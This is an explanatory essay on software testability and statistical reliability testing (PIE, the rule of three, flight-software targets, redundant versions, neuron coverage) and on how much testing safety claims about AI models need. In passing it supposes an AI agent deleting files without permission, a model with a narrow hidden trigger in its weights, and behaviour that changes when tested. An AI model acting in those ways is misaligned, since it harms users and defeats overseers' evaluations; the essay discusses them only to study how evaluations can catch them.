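# How much testing a safety claim about an AI model needs, and whether ease of testing belongs to the model

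## What testability means in software engineering

Software testability is how easily testing would reveal a fault in a program, given a testing method and a limit on testing resources. Faults in some programs appear almost immediately, while other programs run correctly through millions of tests and still contain a fault that a customer encounters in the first week. Engineers estimate testability to plan their work and to interpret test results. Tests that find no faults are good evidence that a program has none if its testability is high, but weak evidence if it is low.

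Much of the evidence about advanced AI models also consists of clean test results. A developer claims that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, or will almost never do it, and supports the claim with tests in which the model did not do it. Many software engineers hold that ease of testing depends on the program, the tests, and the budget for running them. If the same is true of AI models, the claim "this model is easy to check" is incomplete unless it specifies who is checking, how, and with how much money.

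A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. A system's test suite is the collection of tests that testers run on it. Coverage is the share of the system's parts or behaviours that the suite has exercised, such as the share of its lines of code that at least one test runs. The test budget is the limit on the number of tests, computing, staff time, calendar time or money that testers may use. This budget always constrains testing because, according to *Software Testing*, a chapter in SWEBOK, a guide to the profession, testers pick a finite set of cases from a range of possible inputs that is usually infinite.

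An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong, such as a rule, a reference answer, a person or another program. In fuzz testing, where testers feed a program large amounts of random input, the traditional oracle is a very crude rule that the program fails only if it crashes or hangs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used this rule, and even then the main difficulty was telling a program that had hung from one that was waiting for more input. Most software needs a more precise oracle, and sometimes nobody can supply one. In *Testability First!*, Ghafari, Eggiman and Nierstrasz (2019) examined 200 bugs in a mail platform at a large Swiss logistics company and judged 140 of them hard to test for. One of the main reasons was that correct behaviour had no exact definition, as with a progress bar that appears in the wrong place.

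Engineers do not agree on a single definition of testability. In *A survey on software testability*, Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan (2018) reviewed 208 papers going back to 1982 and found the definitions split about evenly between how little work testing takes and how easily testing reveals faults. They prefer a definition that includes both. For a safety claim, how easily testing reveals faults matters more, because a test suite can be easy to write and quick to run and still miss the faults.

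### Controllability and observability

Freedman's *Testability of Software Components* (1991) applied two ideas from the study of dynamical systems and hardware to programs. A component is controllable if, for every output it should be able to produce, some input produces that output. It is observable if its output depends only on its input, so that different outputs always come from different inputs.

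His example is a function that takes a small number and should return red, yellow or green. A tester enters 0 and gets red, then enters 0 again four tests later and gets green. Something other than the input is affecting the result, perhaps a value left over from an earlier run, so the function is not observable. Yellow never appears, either because the specification is wrong or because yellow depends on a condition the tester does not know about, so the function is not controllable. These results do not prove that the function contains a fault, but they mean that the tester needs a larger suite and will have trouble interpreting its results.

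Programmers can fix this by turning the hidden condition into an explicit input. For example, a function might multiply its input by a number stored elsewhere in the program. Given an input of 3, it returns 0 when the stored number is 0 and 6 when the stored number is 2. If programmers rewrite it to take both numbers as inputs, the same inputs always produce the same output. But Freedman noted that the component the testers test may then differ from the one the company deploys.

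Engineers now mostly use both words more loosely, in the sense that Robert Binder gave them in 1994. Testers must be able to control a component's input and internal state to know what caused an output, and they must be able to see the output to know what the component did with the input. *How Testable is Business Software?* (Schrammel, 2020) gives an example of each problem. A shop's program marks a product as expired 30 days after it arrives. Waiting 30 days would make a test too slow, so the programmers have to let testers substitute a fake clock. Another program catches an error while sending a message, logs it and carries on, so a test has nothing to check.

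Schrammel analysed 40 collections of Java code, about 8 million lines, and found that on average 21% of the lines were not unit-testable, meaning a programmer could not easily test them in small isolated pieces. The analysis errs on the side of calling code testable, so the true share of untestable lines is probably higher.

### Why a fault stays hidden

Controllability and observability describe what testers can do to a program. In the early 1990s Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, looked at the same problem from the side of the fault. They defined testability as the probability that tests will reveal a fault if one exists, and they listed three things that must happen, in order, before a fault causes a visible failure:

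1. The input makes the faulty line run.
2. The faulty line corrupts the program's state, that is, the values it holds in memory.
3. The corrupted state reaches the output.

Suppose a shop's program is supposed to double the loyalty points on a member's order, but a programmer typed "+ 2" instead of "× 2". Orders from non-members never reach that line. An order worth 2 points comes to 4 either way, so the line runs but gives the correct result. An order worth 5 points comes to 7 instead of 10, which corrupts the program's state. But if the program only tells customers whether they have passed 1,000 points, nearly all of them will still see the right message.

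Voas and Miller estimated each probability by experiment, in a method called PIE (for propagation, infection and execution). For execution, they add a print command at a line, run the program on random inputs and count how often it prints. For infection, they make a small deliberate change to the line, called a mutant, and count how often the program's state comes out different. If the line runs 1,000 times and the state differs 345 times, the estimate is 0.345. For propagation, they stop the program just after the line, put a random value into one variable, let it continue and see whether the output changes. If the output changes in three of ten trials, the estimate is 0.3. If one input in ten reaches the line, a rough combined estimate is 0.1 × 0.345 × 0.3, which means about one random test in a hundred would reveal a fault in that line.

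PIE needs no oracle, because it checks only whether the output changed, not whether it was right. Coverage is a limited measure because it concerns only the first of PIE's conditions, that the faulty code runs. A single test fully covers a program with no branches, so by that standard the program is as testable as possible, yet its faults may rarely corrupt its data, or the corruption may disappear before it reaches the output. Voas and Miller found that faults tend to stay hidden where a program turns many possible inputs into few possible outputs, as when it keeps only the remainder of a division. They advised making such components return more of their internal state, although this goes against the usual rule that a component should hide its workings.

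They hoped to combine PIE with ordinary random testing. A long run of tests without failure makes a large fault, meaning one that causes frequent failures, unlikely. If PIE also suggests that any fault in the program would be large, then a fault of any size is unlikely. This would help most with software such as flight control, where the required reliability is so high that random testing alone soon becomes impractical. Voas and Miller called the technique experimental and did not know whether anyone could write industrial programs testable enough for it to work. It did not catch on. The estimates need a very thorough set of test runs, which engineers seldom have before testing starts.

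### One bad input in four billion

A program might take one 32-bit number and fail only when that number is 3,735,928,559. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) contains a function with this kind of check. A 32-bit number has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible values, so a random test has a chance of about one in 4.3 billion of triggering the failure.

A tester who wants to be sure has to try every value once. Drawing 4.3 billion values at random has only about a 63% chance of hitting the bad value, because some values will repeat and others will never come up. Reaching 99% takes nearly 20 billion draws. At a million tests a second, trying every value once takes 72 minutes, which is practical for most projects. If the failure needs a particular pair of 32-bit numbers, trying every pair at the same rate takes about 585,000 years.

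Someone who reads the code sees a line that compares the input with 3,735,928,559, wonders why it is there, and runs one test.

Only the first of Voas and Miller's conditions is hard to meet here, because the faulty line almost never runs but causes a visible failure whenever it does.

A tester can do better than chance without reading the code. *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes a small function with five possible paths, one of which requires a 32-bit input to equal 42. A standard fuzzer found four of them in 12 hours. The researchers' own tool, which did not analyse the code, measured how close each run came to flipping a branch and used the measurements to choose the next inputs. It found all five paths in 0.27 seconds with 372 inputs. The researchers built the example to demonstrate their tool, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary programs. But both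 tools tested the same function, so the difference came from the method of testing.

### Whether testability belongs to the program

For this reason, engineers often call testability extrinsic, meaning that it depends on things outside the program. Voas and Miller formally define it as a function of a program and a way of choosing inputs. One definition that Garousi and colleagues collected refers to ease of testing "by a particular tester and test process, in a given context". The international standard ISO 25010 defines testability by how effectively and efficiently testers can set test criteria and check whether they are met. *A Testability Analysis Framework for Non-Functional Properties* (2018) interprets this as making testability relative to the criteria chosen.

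Other sources treat testability as a property of the thing being tested. An American military standard for electronic equipment defines it as "a design characteristic", and an older ISO standard describes it in terms of attributes of the software. Some researchers seem to hold both views. In *Learning to predict test effectiveness*, Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa (2022) call their measure, "Coverageability", an inherent feature of source code, but define it as the coverage that tests can be expected to reach with a given test budget. In practice, they ran the same test generator on every program and compared the results.

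This works as long as the order of the programs does not depend on the choice of tester, which is not guaranteed. A random tester will almost certainly never catch the fault in the program that fails on 3,735,928,559, but someone reading the code may well find the suspicious number in minutes. Another program might fail on one input in a thousand because of a subtle rounding error spread over several files. A random tester will probably catch that error within a few thousand runs, while someone reading the code may well miss it altogether. The two testers would rank the programs in opposite orders, and neither would be wrong. So a program's design matters, often a great deal, but a score for the program alone still depends on the choice of tester.

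### Test effort relative to test quality

A more everyday difficulty is that real programs come with test suites of very different quality. Researchers had tried to learn which features of code make it hard to test by looking at how large its tests were, on the assumption that large suites mean hard code. But a small suite may only mean that the programmers gave up early. Terragni, Salza and Pezzè (2020), in *Measuring Software Testability Modulo Test Quality*, corrected for this by dividing test effort by test quality. They illustrate the step with two invented classes (a class is a unit of code in the Java language):

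| | Lines of code | Tests | Lines covered | Tests ÷ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Second class | 50 | 30 | 90% | 33.3 |

Going by the number of tests, the first class looks easier. After the division it looks three times as hard.

Mutation analysis, like coverage, measures the quality of a test suite. A tool makes many copies of a program, puts one small artificial fault in each, and runs the test suite on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that make at least one test fail. It is a stricter measure than coverage, because a test can run a faulty line without checking anything the fault affects.

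Terragni and colleagues applied the method to 9,861 classes from 1,186 open-source projects and compared 28 features of the code with six measures of test effort, 168 pairs in all. Only one pair correlated strongly before they divided test effort by mutation score, and 34 did afterward. The correlation between a class's length and its number of tests, for example, rose from 0.35 to 0.58.

The division assumes, optimistically, that quality rises in proportion to effort. The last tenth of a program's lines is usually the hardest to reach, so the figure of 100 for the first class is probably too low. Some of the improvement could also be an artefact, because if long classes tend to have poor test suites, dividing by quality automatically raises their figures and strengthens the link with length. Test effort here means the size and complexity of the test code, because nobody had recorded the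 hours spent on it. Still, the division makes two projects with very different habits roughly comparable. The idea is also easy to transfer, since a count of tests means little without some measure of what those tests could have caught.

### Measuring testability with seeded faults

Terragni and colleagues worked from tests that people had already written, whereas Guglielmo, Mariani and Denaro (2024), in *Measuring Software Testability via Automatically Generated Test Cases*, generate tests automatically. They plant artificial faults in a Java program, give the generator two to 20 minutes per run, depending on class size, and see which faults it can expose.

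One of their sample faults replaces a multiplication by 100 with an addition of 100. The generator finds it at once by entering 0 and reading the result. Another fault makes the program give 1 instead of −1. To expose it, a test must set a mode to 10, set a scale to more than a million, enter a negative sensor reading, trigger an update and then read the result. The generator consistently fails to do this, and a human tester would need to think about it too.

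A failure of this kind could come from a limitation of the test generator, which cannot, for example, create the configuration file that some of the code reads. The researchers therefore run the generator again on a version of the program in which it can set every internal variable directly. If it still cannot reach a planted fault, they drop that fault from the count. They calculate two shares from the faults that remain. Controllability is the share of faulty lines that generated tests can reach through the program's ordinary interface. Observability is the share on which a generated test detects the fault. Testability is the product of the two, so a component that scores 0.8 and 0.5 has a testability of 0.4.

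They tried this on 598 methods (small named pieces of code) from three large projects and got usable estimates for 415. Where the estimate was low, the tests that human developers had written tended to be more complex. The correlations were moderate, from 0.41 to 0.51 in absolute value, and in one project three simple measures of the code did better. The estimates had little to do with the length of the code, so they seem to capture something that counting lines does not. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates depend on one generator and one set of artificial faults, and that other tools might have given different results.

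### Seven assumptions behind the software view

These methods rely on conditions that engineers seldom need to state, because much ordinary software meets them. No method needs all of these conditions. Random testing, for example, works without access to the code.

1. *An oracle exists.* Someone or something can say whether an output is right, cheaply enough to do so for every test.
2. *Inputs that take the same path behave alike.* Freedman describes an effective test as one that runs a single input from each class of equivalent inputs, and common fuzzers discard any input that follows a path they have already seen. If two inputs on one path can behave differently, coverage promises more than it delivers.
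3. *Seeded faults resemble real ones.* A suite that catches every swapped plus sign may still miss a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted.
4. *Use resembles testing.* A failure rate measured on one mix of inputs holds for that mix. Engineers call the frequency of each kind of input in real use the operational profile, and they try to test with something close to it.
5. *The system people use is the system that testers tested, with the same resources.* This covers the code itself and also the time, memory and tools available to it.
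6. *Behaviour does not depend on being tested.* The program does the same thing with the same input whether a tester or a customer enters it.
7. *The tester can read the code.* This is what reduced four billion tests to one.

### What changes with AI models

The AI models discussed here take in text, and often images, and produce text. A model's output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers or more that are set by training rather than written by a programmer. A prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text roughly the length of a short word, and a token budget limits how many a model may use on one attempt at a task. Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Such a model is not observable in Freedman's sense, for the same reason that a random number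 generator is not. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal on its own.

Claims about models come in two kinds that need different evidence. A capability claim concerns what a model can or cannot do when someone tries hard to make it succeed, for example that it cannot break into a well-defended computer network. This effort is called elicitation and may involve better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, but no number of failures proves it, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. A tendency claim concerns what a model does, or how often, under stated conditions of use, for example that it deletes files without permission in fewer than one session in a million. One bad case is little evidence for or against such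 a claim, so testers need to measure the rate in sessions like the real ones.

Testers with black-box access to a model see only its inputs and outputs, while those with white-box access also see its weights and internal activity. The terms come from software testing, but the comparison is limited because white-box access to a program means access to its source code, where a person can read the line that checks for 3,735,928,559. A model may have an equally narrow trigger, but its weights will contain no such line. Only experiments can show how much of the code reader's advantage testers get from white-box access to a model.

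The counterpart of testability for AI models is evaluability, or how much effort it takes to support or refute a stated claim about a model. How far evaluability can be separated from the model depends on the answers to three questions.

*Can evaluability be stated for a model alone?* Strictly speaking, testability can't be stated for a program alone, but engineers can compare programs by using the same testing tool and budget for each.

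Testers can make a program easier to test without changing it. The better fuzzer found the fifth path in a function that nobody had altered, whereas Freedman's extra inputs and Schrammel's fake clock required programmers to rewrite the code.

Experience with programs suggests that a result for one AI model may not hold for another. *Towards Evidence-based Testability Measurements* (Guglielmo, Riboni and Denaro, 2021) notes that studies disagree about which features of code predict testability, and that predictors trained on past projects rarely stay accurate on new ones.

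## Flight software and one failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities require that a critical system on a civil airliner fail catastrophically less than once in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies this requirement to a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years and the system only just meets the requirement, there is about a one in ten chance that it fails catastrophically at least once. An airliner has many such systems, so a much laxer figure would be hard to defend. However, it is difficult to show that a given piece of software meets the requirement.

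### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share p of its inputs, and testers draw inputs independently from the mix it will meet in use. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean tests, the testers can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a probability of at most α, they can rule out p when

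(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p when p is small, gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p.

Statisticians usually set α to 0.05 and call this 95% confidence. Since ln(20) is nearly 3, n clean tests give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 300 clean tests support a claim that the program fails on fewer than 1% of inputs. Going from 95% to 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6, which takes only about 50% more tests, whereas showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

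The same formula applies when we count hours of operation instead of separate tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would need about 342 years. If the program fails and programmers repair it, the count has to start again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

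Butler and Finelli of NASA used a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if a system exactly meets this target, testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

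### Extrapolation and faster testing

One way engineers have tried to get around these numbers is to extrapolate from the history of repairs. A reliability growth model uses the times between successive failures, as programmers fix one bug after another, to predict the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six versions. Extending the trend, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

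This happens because testers first find the bugs that cause frequent failures. The remaining bugs cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini show the effect in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

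Running tests faster than real time helps for some systems. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing that Butler and Finelli calculated shrinks to 1.3 years. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at a tenth of a second per input saves no time.

Computers have since become much faster, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) Littlewood and Strigini agreed that testers could now simulate far more operation than in 1993. They thought that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is faithful and whether the oracle detects every failure. By the formula, if the oracle detects only half of all failures, testers need twice as many clean tests for the same claim. If it never detects some kind of failure, no number of tests can support the claim.

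### What prior evidence adds

Engineers know something about a flight control program before they test it. They may have built similar systems, and they will have reviewed the design. In Bayesian statistics, an observer can include this evidence in a prior belief about the failure rate, stated as a probability distribution, and then update that belief with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who has no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is

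t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. Its chance of lasting a billion more is one in a million. This observer would need to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

A more favourable prior reduces the testing needed, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. In another of their examples, a program must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and testers have time for only a thousand. One prior that leads to the required conclusion already gives the program a 46% chance before any testing, and a thousand hours without failure raise that to 50%.

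The 46% needs its own justification, which could be a good track record. If a company's method has produced an adequate system in all of n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the eleventh project resembles the first ten and that someone has established that those ten systems were adequate.

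Outside software, engineers can also rely on safety margins. A bridge that holds twice the expected load will almost certainly hold the expected load. Engineers can rarely argue this way about software, because a tiny change in input can change the output completely. Several sources of evidence together support a stronger claim than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be far too small to meet the strictest requirements.

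Regulators had already noticed the gap. The billion-hour requirement formally excludes software faults, and the aviation guidelines for software set no numerical target for errors, on the grounds that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". They prescribe good engineering practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

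### Redundant versions

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems out of unreliable parts by duplicating them. The software equivalent is to have three teams write the same program separately, run all three versions, and use the majority answer. The system then gives a wrong answer only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, any pair fails together with probability 10⁻¹². There are three pairs, so the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could check one version's rate with three million tests without a failure, which take about five weeks at one a second, and then calculate the system's rate by multiplication.

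But programmers' mistakes are not independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and other researchers confirmed the result.

One reason is that people make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, which makes versions fail together even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two given versions fail together on one in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%), which is a hundred times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

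The second version still helps in this example, since joint failures are ten times rarer than single ones, but it is hard to know how much. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence that the versions fail independently would understate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. To find out how much the second version helps, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which again requires testing for a very rare event.

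### A minimum failure rate for any fault

Hamlet and Voas, in *Faults on Its Sleeve* (1993), thought that reliability beyond 100 million failure-free runs would probably remain untestable forever by direct means. Their alternative was to bring testability into the calculation. Suppose engineers know that any fault in the program, if there is one, would make it fail on at least a share h of test inputs. A faulty program then passes T tests with probability at most (1 − h)ᵀ, so T clean tests give a confidence of

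1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

that the program has no fault at all. If h is one in 1,000, about 3,000 clean tests give 95% confidence.

This is the rule of three again, with h in place of p. It requires far fewer tests because the calculation no longer includes the one-in-a-billion requirement. A program with no faults meets that requirement and any stricter one, so the number of tests depends only on how rarely a fault could cause a failure.

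Showing that a program is fault-free has a further advantage for software that will be used for many years. A program that runs 20 times a second for ten years runs about 6.3 billion times. To have a 99% chance of never failing over that time, it would need either a failure rate below roughly one in 600 billion runs or a 99% probability of having no faults.

The argument now depends on h, which Voas and Miller hoped to estimate with PIE, their method of measuring how often a fault at each line would run, corrupt the program's state and affect the output.

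### When higher testability does harm

In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) thought the idea useful but found two mistakes in how its supporters had applied it.

The first was to treat 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the program is fault-free. Suppose 200 of 10,000 programs are fault-free, and each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a test series. All 200 fault-free programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones, so a program that passes has a 29% chance of being fault-free (200 out of 690). This result depends on the prior as much as Littlewood and Strigini's did.

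The second mistake was to assume that higher testability is always good. Programmers can raise h by making a program more likely to fail whenever something goes wrong inside it. Testers will then find faults sooner, but any fault they miss will cause more failures in use, so the net effect can be good or bad. The figures below come from applying Bertolino and Strigini's formula to a program that had a 10% chance of being fault-free before testing and has passed 1,000 tests. They assume a perfect oracle and the same mix of inputs in testing and use.

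| Failure rate if the program is faulty (h) | Chance that a faulty program passes | Chance that a program that passed is fault-free | Expected failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 11% | 1 in 11,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 23% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 99.96% | 1 in 257,000 |

Raising h from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 makes the program almost nine times worse in use, although it passed the same tests and is more likely to be fault-free. Raising h to one in 100 makes it far better, because hardly any faulty programs pass the tests. With more tests, or a stronger prior belief that the program is fault-free, raising h starts to help at a lower value.

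Bertolino and Strigini's remedy is to help testers notice errors without making the program fail more often. They define testability as the probability that the oracle rejects a test of a faulty program, so a better oracle raises it. The oracle might check values inside the program as well as its output, and raise an alarm when a quantity that should never be negative falls below zero, even if the final answer is right. Similarly, when three versions of a program vote, the vote prevents a single version's failure from affecting the passengers, but testers can still record the disagreement.

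Testers can make some of these improvements without changing the program, for example by watching its memory from outside. Others require programmers to insert checks into the code. If they remove the checks before release, the company deploys a different program from the one the testers tested. Bertolino and Strigini suggest leaving the checks in, or running both versions side by side and investigating any difference.

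The deeper problem, they thought, was that nobody could reliably measure h for the programs that matter most. Engineers estimate it by planting simple artificial faults. The faults that survive in a large, mature program tend to be subtle, such as a mismatch between two modules, and may be much harder to detect. Debugging also lowers testability, because it removes the faults that are easiest to find. An estimate of h that was accurate early in testing may therefore be too high by the end.

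### Proving most of a program and sampling the rest

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids needing h by using logical proof wherever possible. Its tool, DiSE, divides a program's inputs into regions, tries to prove what the program does in each, and runs random tests only where the proof fails.

They illustrate it with a simplified safety monitor that takes one number, usually a small one. For any number below 50, it correctly outputs "safe". For larger numbers, the output depends on a complicated condition and may be wrong. DiSE runs a few inputs and records which branches they take. It then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether any input below 50 could take a different path. The solver proves that none can. Inputs below 50 make up 99.43% of use, so this one query covers nearly all of it. The solver cannot resolve the complicated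 condition, so DiSE tests the remaining 0.57% at random. Ordinary random testing would reach that region only about once in 176 runs.

The effect on the test budget is simple to calculate. Let w be the share of use that remains unproved, and let τ be the highest acceptable failure rate overall. Failures can occur only in the unproved region, so the failure rate inside it may be as high as τ/w. By the rule of three, testers need

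3w / τ

clean tests in that region. For a target of one failure in a billion runs, pure random testing needs three billion. If proof covers all but a thousandth of use, three million are enough, and if it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 are. Once w is no larger than τ, testers need no tests at all.

Those budgets are calculations, and the tool's measured results are much more modest. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs from a public collection and could evaluate 126. Of the rest, 158 used features the tool does not support, such as pointers, and 147 exceeded the time limit. With at most 2,000 test runs per program, DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126. Its median margin of error was 0.003, far larger than one in a billion. Pure random testing had a smaller median margin, 0.0005, and did better on 62 programs, though it never gave an exact answer.

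DiSE needs code it can read because its proofs are about branch conditions, such as "the input is below 50". It collects these conditions as the program runs and passes them to the solver. When the code contains an operation the solver cannot represent, DiSE leaves that region unproved. If DiSE could read none of the code, w would be 1 and the budget would be back at three billion.

### A known mix of inputs and readable code

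Every test budget above that bounds a failure rate assumes that testers know how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose a program fails on half the inputs of some kind, and that kind makes up one input in 100,000 during testing but one in 100 in use. The program will probably pass 3,000 tests, which would support a claim that it fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, but in use it will fail on about one in 200. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the reliability of the same operating system varies greatly from site to site, and they knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

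Readable code reduces the number of tests needed and, because it allows proof, makes the result less dependent on a correct forecast of use. In the safety monitor, each input number is 10% less likely than the one before. If it were only 5% less likely, inputs of 50 or more would make up 8.1% of use instead of 0.57%, and the number of random tests needed would rise fourteenfold. The proof for inputs below 50 would still hold.

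Testers who can't see the code have to rely on sampling. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that buys a trained controller, for example one that adjusts a mobile phone network, and can only send it inputs and observe its actions. The method runs the controller in independent simulated episodes and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. This is repeated at each level of noise in the sensors and controls, because a bound from one level need not hold at another. The paper's example of an acceptable failure rate is 5%, which 45 episodes without a failure are enough to establish at 90% confidence.

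The developer of an AI agent may want to claim that the agent deletes files without permission in fewer than one session in a million. The developer has the model's weights, but they contain no written branch conditions that a tool like DiSE could pass to a solver. Supporting the claim by sampling alone requires three million sessions with no unauthorised deletions, run under conditions that match how customers will use the agent, and an oracle that would catch every such deletion.

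## Neuron coverage in neural networks

A neural network has no written branch conditions, but anyone with its weights can record what every part does as it runs. In 2017 researchers began using these recordings to measure how much of a network a test suite had exercised, as programmers do with code coverage. The comparison depends on the assumption that inputs that take the same path produce similar behavior.

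### What code coverage tells a programmer

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that tests run. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that tests reach. Suppose a shop's program contains the rule "if the customer is a member, subtract 10%". One test with a member runs every statement in the rule, so statement coverage is 100%, but branch coverage is 50% until another test uses a customer who is not a member.

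Programmers can use low coverage to find code that needs more tests, because code that no test has run could contain any fault. High coverage is much less informative. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which coverage correlated rather poorly with the ability of tests to expose faults. Even low coverage can be ambiguous. If a suite covers 80% of a program, the other 20% may need more tests or may be unreachable, and no general method can decide which.

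Coverage can also limit the chance of meeting untested code. Testers draw inputs at random from the mix they expect in use and consider which blocks of code each input runs. For each block there are three possibilities: every input runs it, no input runs it, or some do. A program with n blocks therefore has 3ⁿ possible descriptions. Walkinshaw and colleagues take a result from the theory of machine learning and apply it to these descriptions. If the number of tests is at least

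(n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with confidence 1 − δ, the description that fits the tests is wrong for at most a share ε of future inputs. An input contradicts the description if it runs a block that no test ran, or skips a block that every test ran.

Their example is a program with 16 blocks that classifies triangles. Setting ε and δ to 10% gives 199 tests. With side lengths from 1 to 10, the line for equilateral triangles first ran on test 112. With lengths up to 100, only one input in 10,000 would reach that line, and 199 tests would probably miss it. The bound allows this because it only limits inputs that reach untested code to fewer than one in ten.

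Like the rule of three, the bound holds only for the mix of inputs the testers drew from. It also concerns only whether code runs, so to conclude that few inputs will *fail*, a programmer has to assume that a block that worked on the tested inputs will work on the others.

### From branches to neurons

A neuron in a neural network is a unit that combines the numbers it receives into one number, its activation, and passes that on. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) counts a neuron as covered if at least one test raises its activation above a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are covered.

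*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, with activations scaled from 0 to 1. One input raises four of the neurons above 0, so coverage at a threshold of 0 is 67%. Only one neuron exceeds 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 17%. If a second input raised two of the other neurons above 0.75, coverage at that threshold would rise to 50%.

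Pei and colleagues needed a new measure because code coverage is almost useless for neural networks. The code that runs a network does much the same thing for every input, and the network's weights hold what it has learned. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input reached 100% code coverage but less than 10% neuron coverage.

To illustrate the idea, they compare a program that, like the one described earlier, fails only on the input 3,735,928,559 with a small network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One of the network's neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. The network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, and ordinary test pictures are very unlikely to include such a face.

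The same example shows a weakness in the measure. A picture of an ordinary face activates the nose neuron, and a picture of a red car activates the red neuron. Together they cover both neurons without testing a red nose. Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, but the mistake depends on both being active at once.

DeepXplore alters inputs both to activate new neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement serves as an oracle, since if two driving networks turn left and a third turns right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The tool found thousands of errors across 15 networks, about one a second on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left in one picture but turned right into a guard rail in a slightly darker copy. Because the tool sought both coverage and disagreement, its success is weak evidence that coverage helps find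 errors. Pei and colleagues thought that high coverage alone might not expose many errors.

### Finer measures

Researchers soon proposed measures that divide a network more finely. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews these measures and applies several to language models. The table gives the results for Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, on 5,000 ordinary texts that the model had classified correctly.

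| Measure | What the tests have to do | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | Raise each neuron above 0.25 | 96.6% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Raise each neuron above 0.75 | 37.1% |
| Multisection coverage | Put each neuron into each of 100 bands within its range in training | 87.5% |
| Boundary coverage | Push each neuron outside its range in training | 45.0% |
| Causality-aware coverage | For each connection, show that one neuron influences the other | 1.7% |

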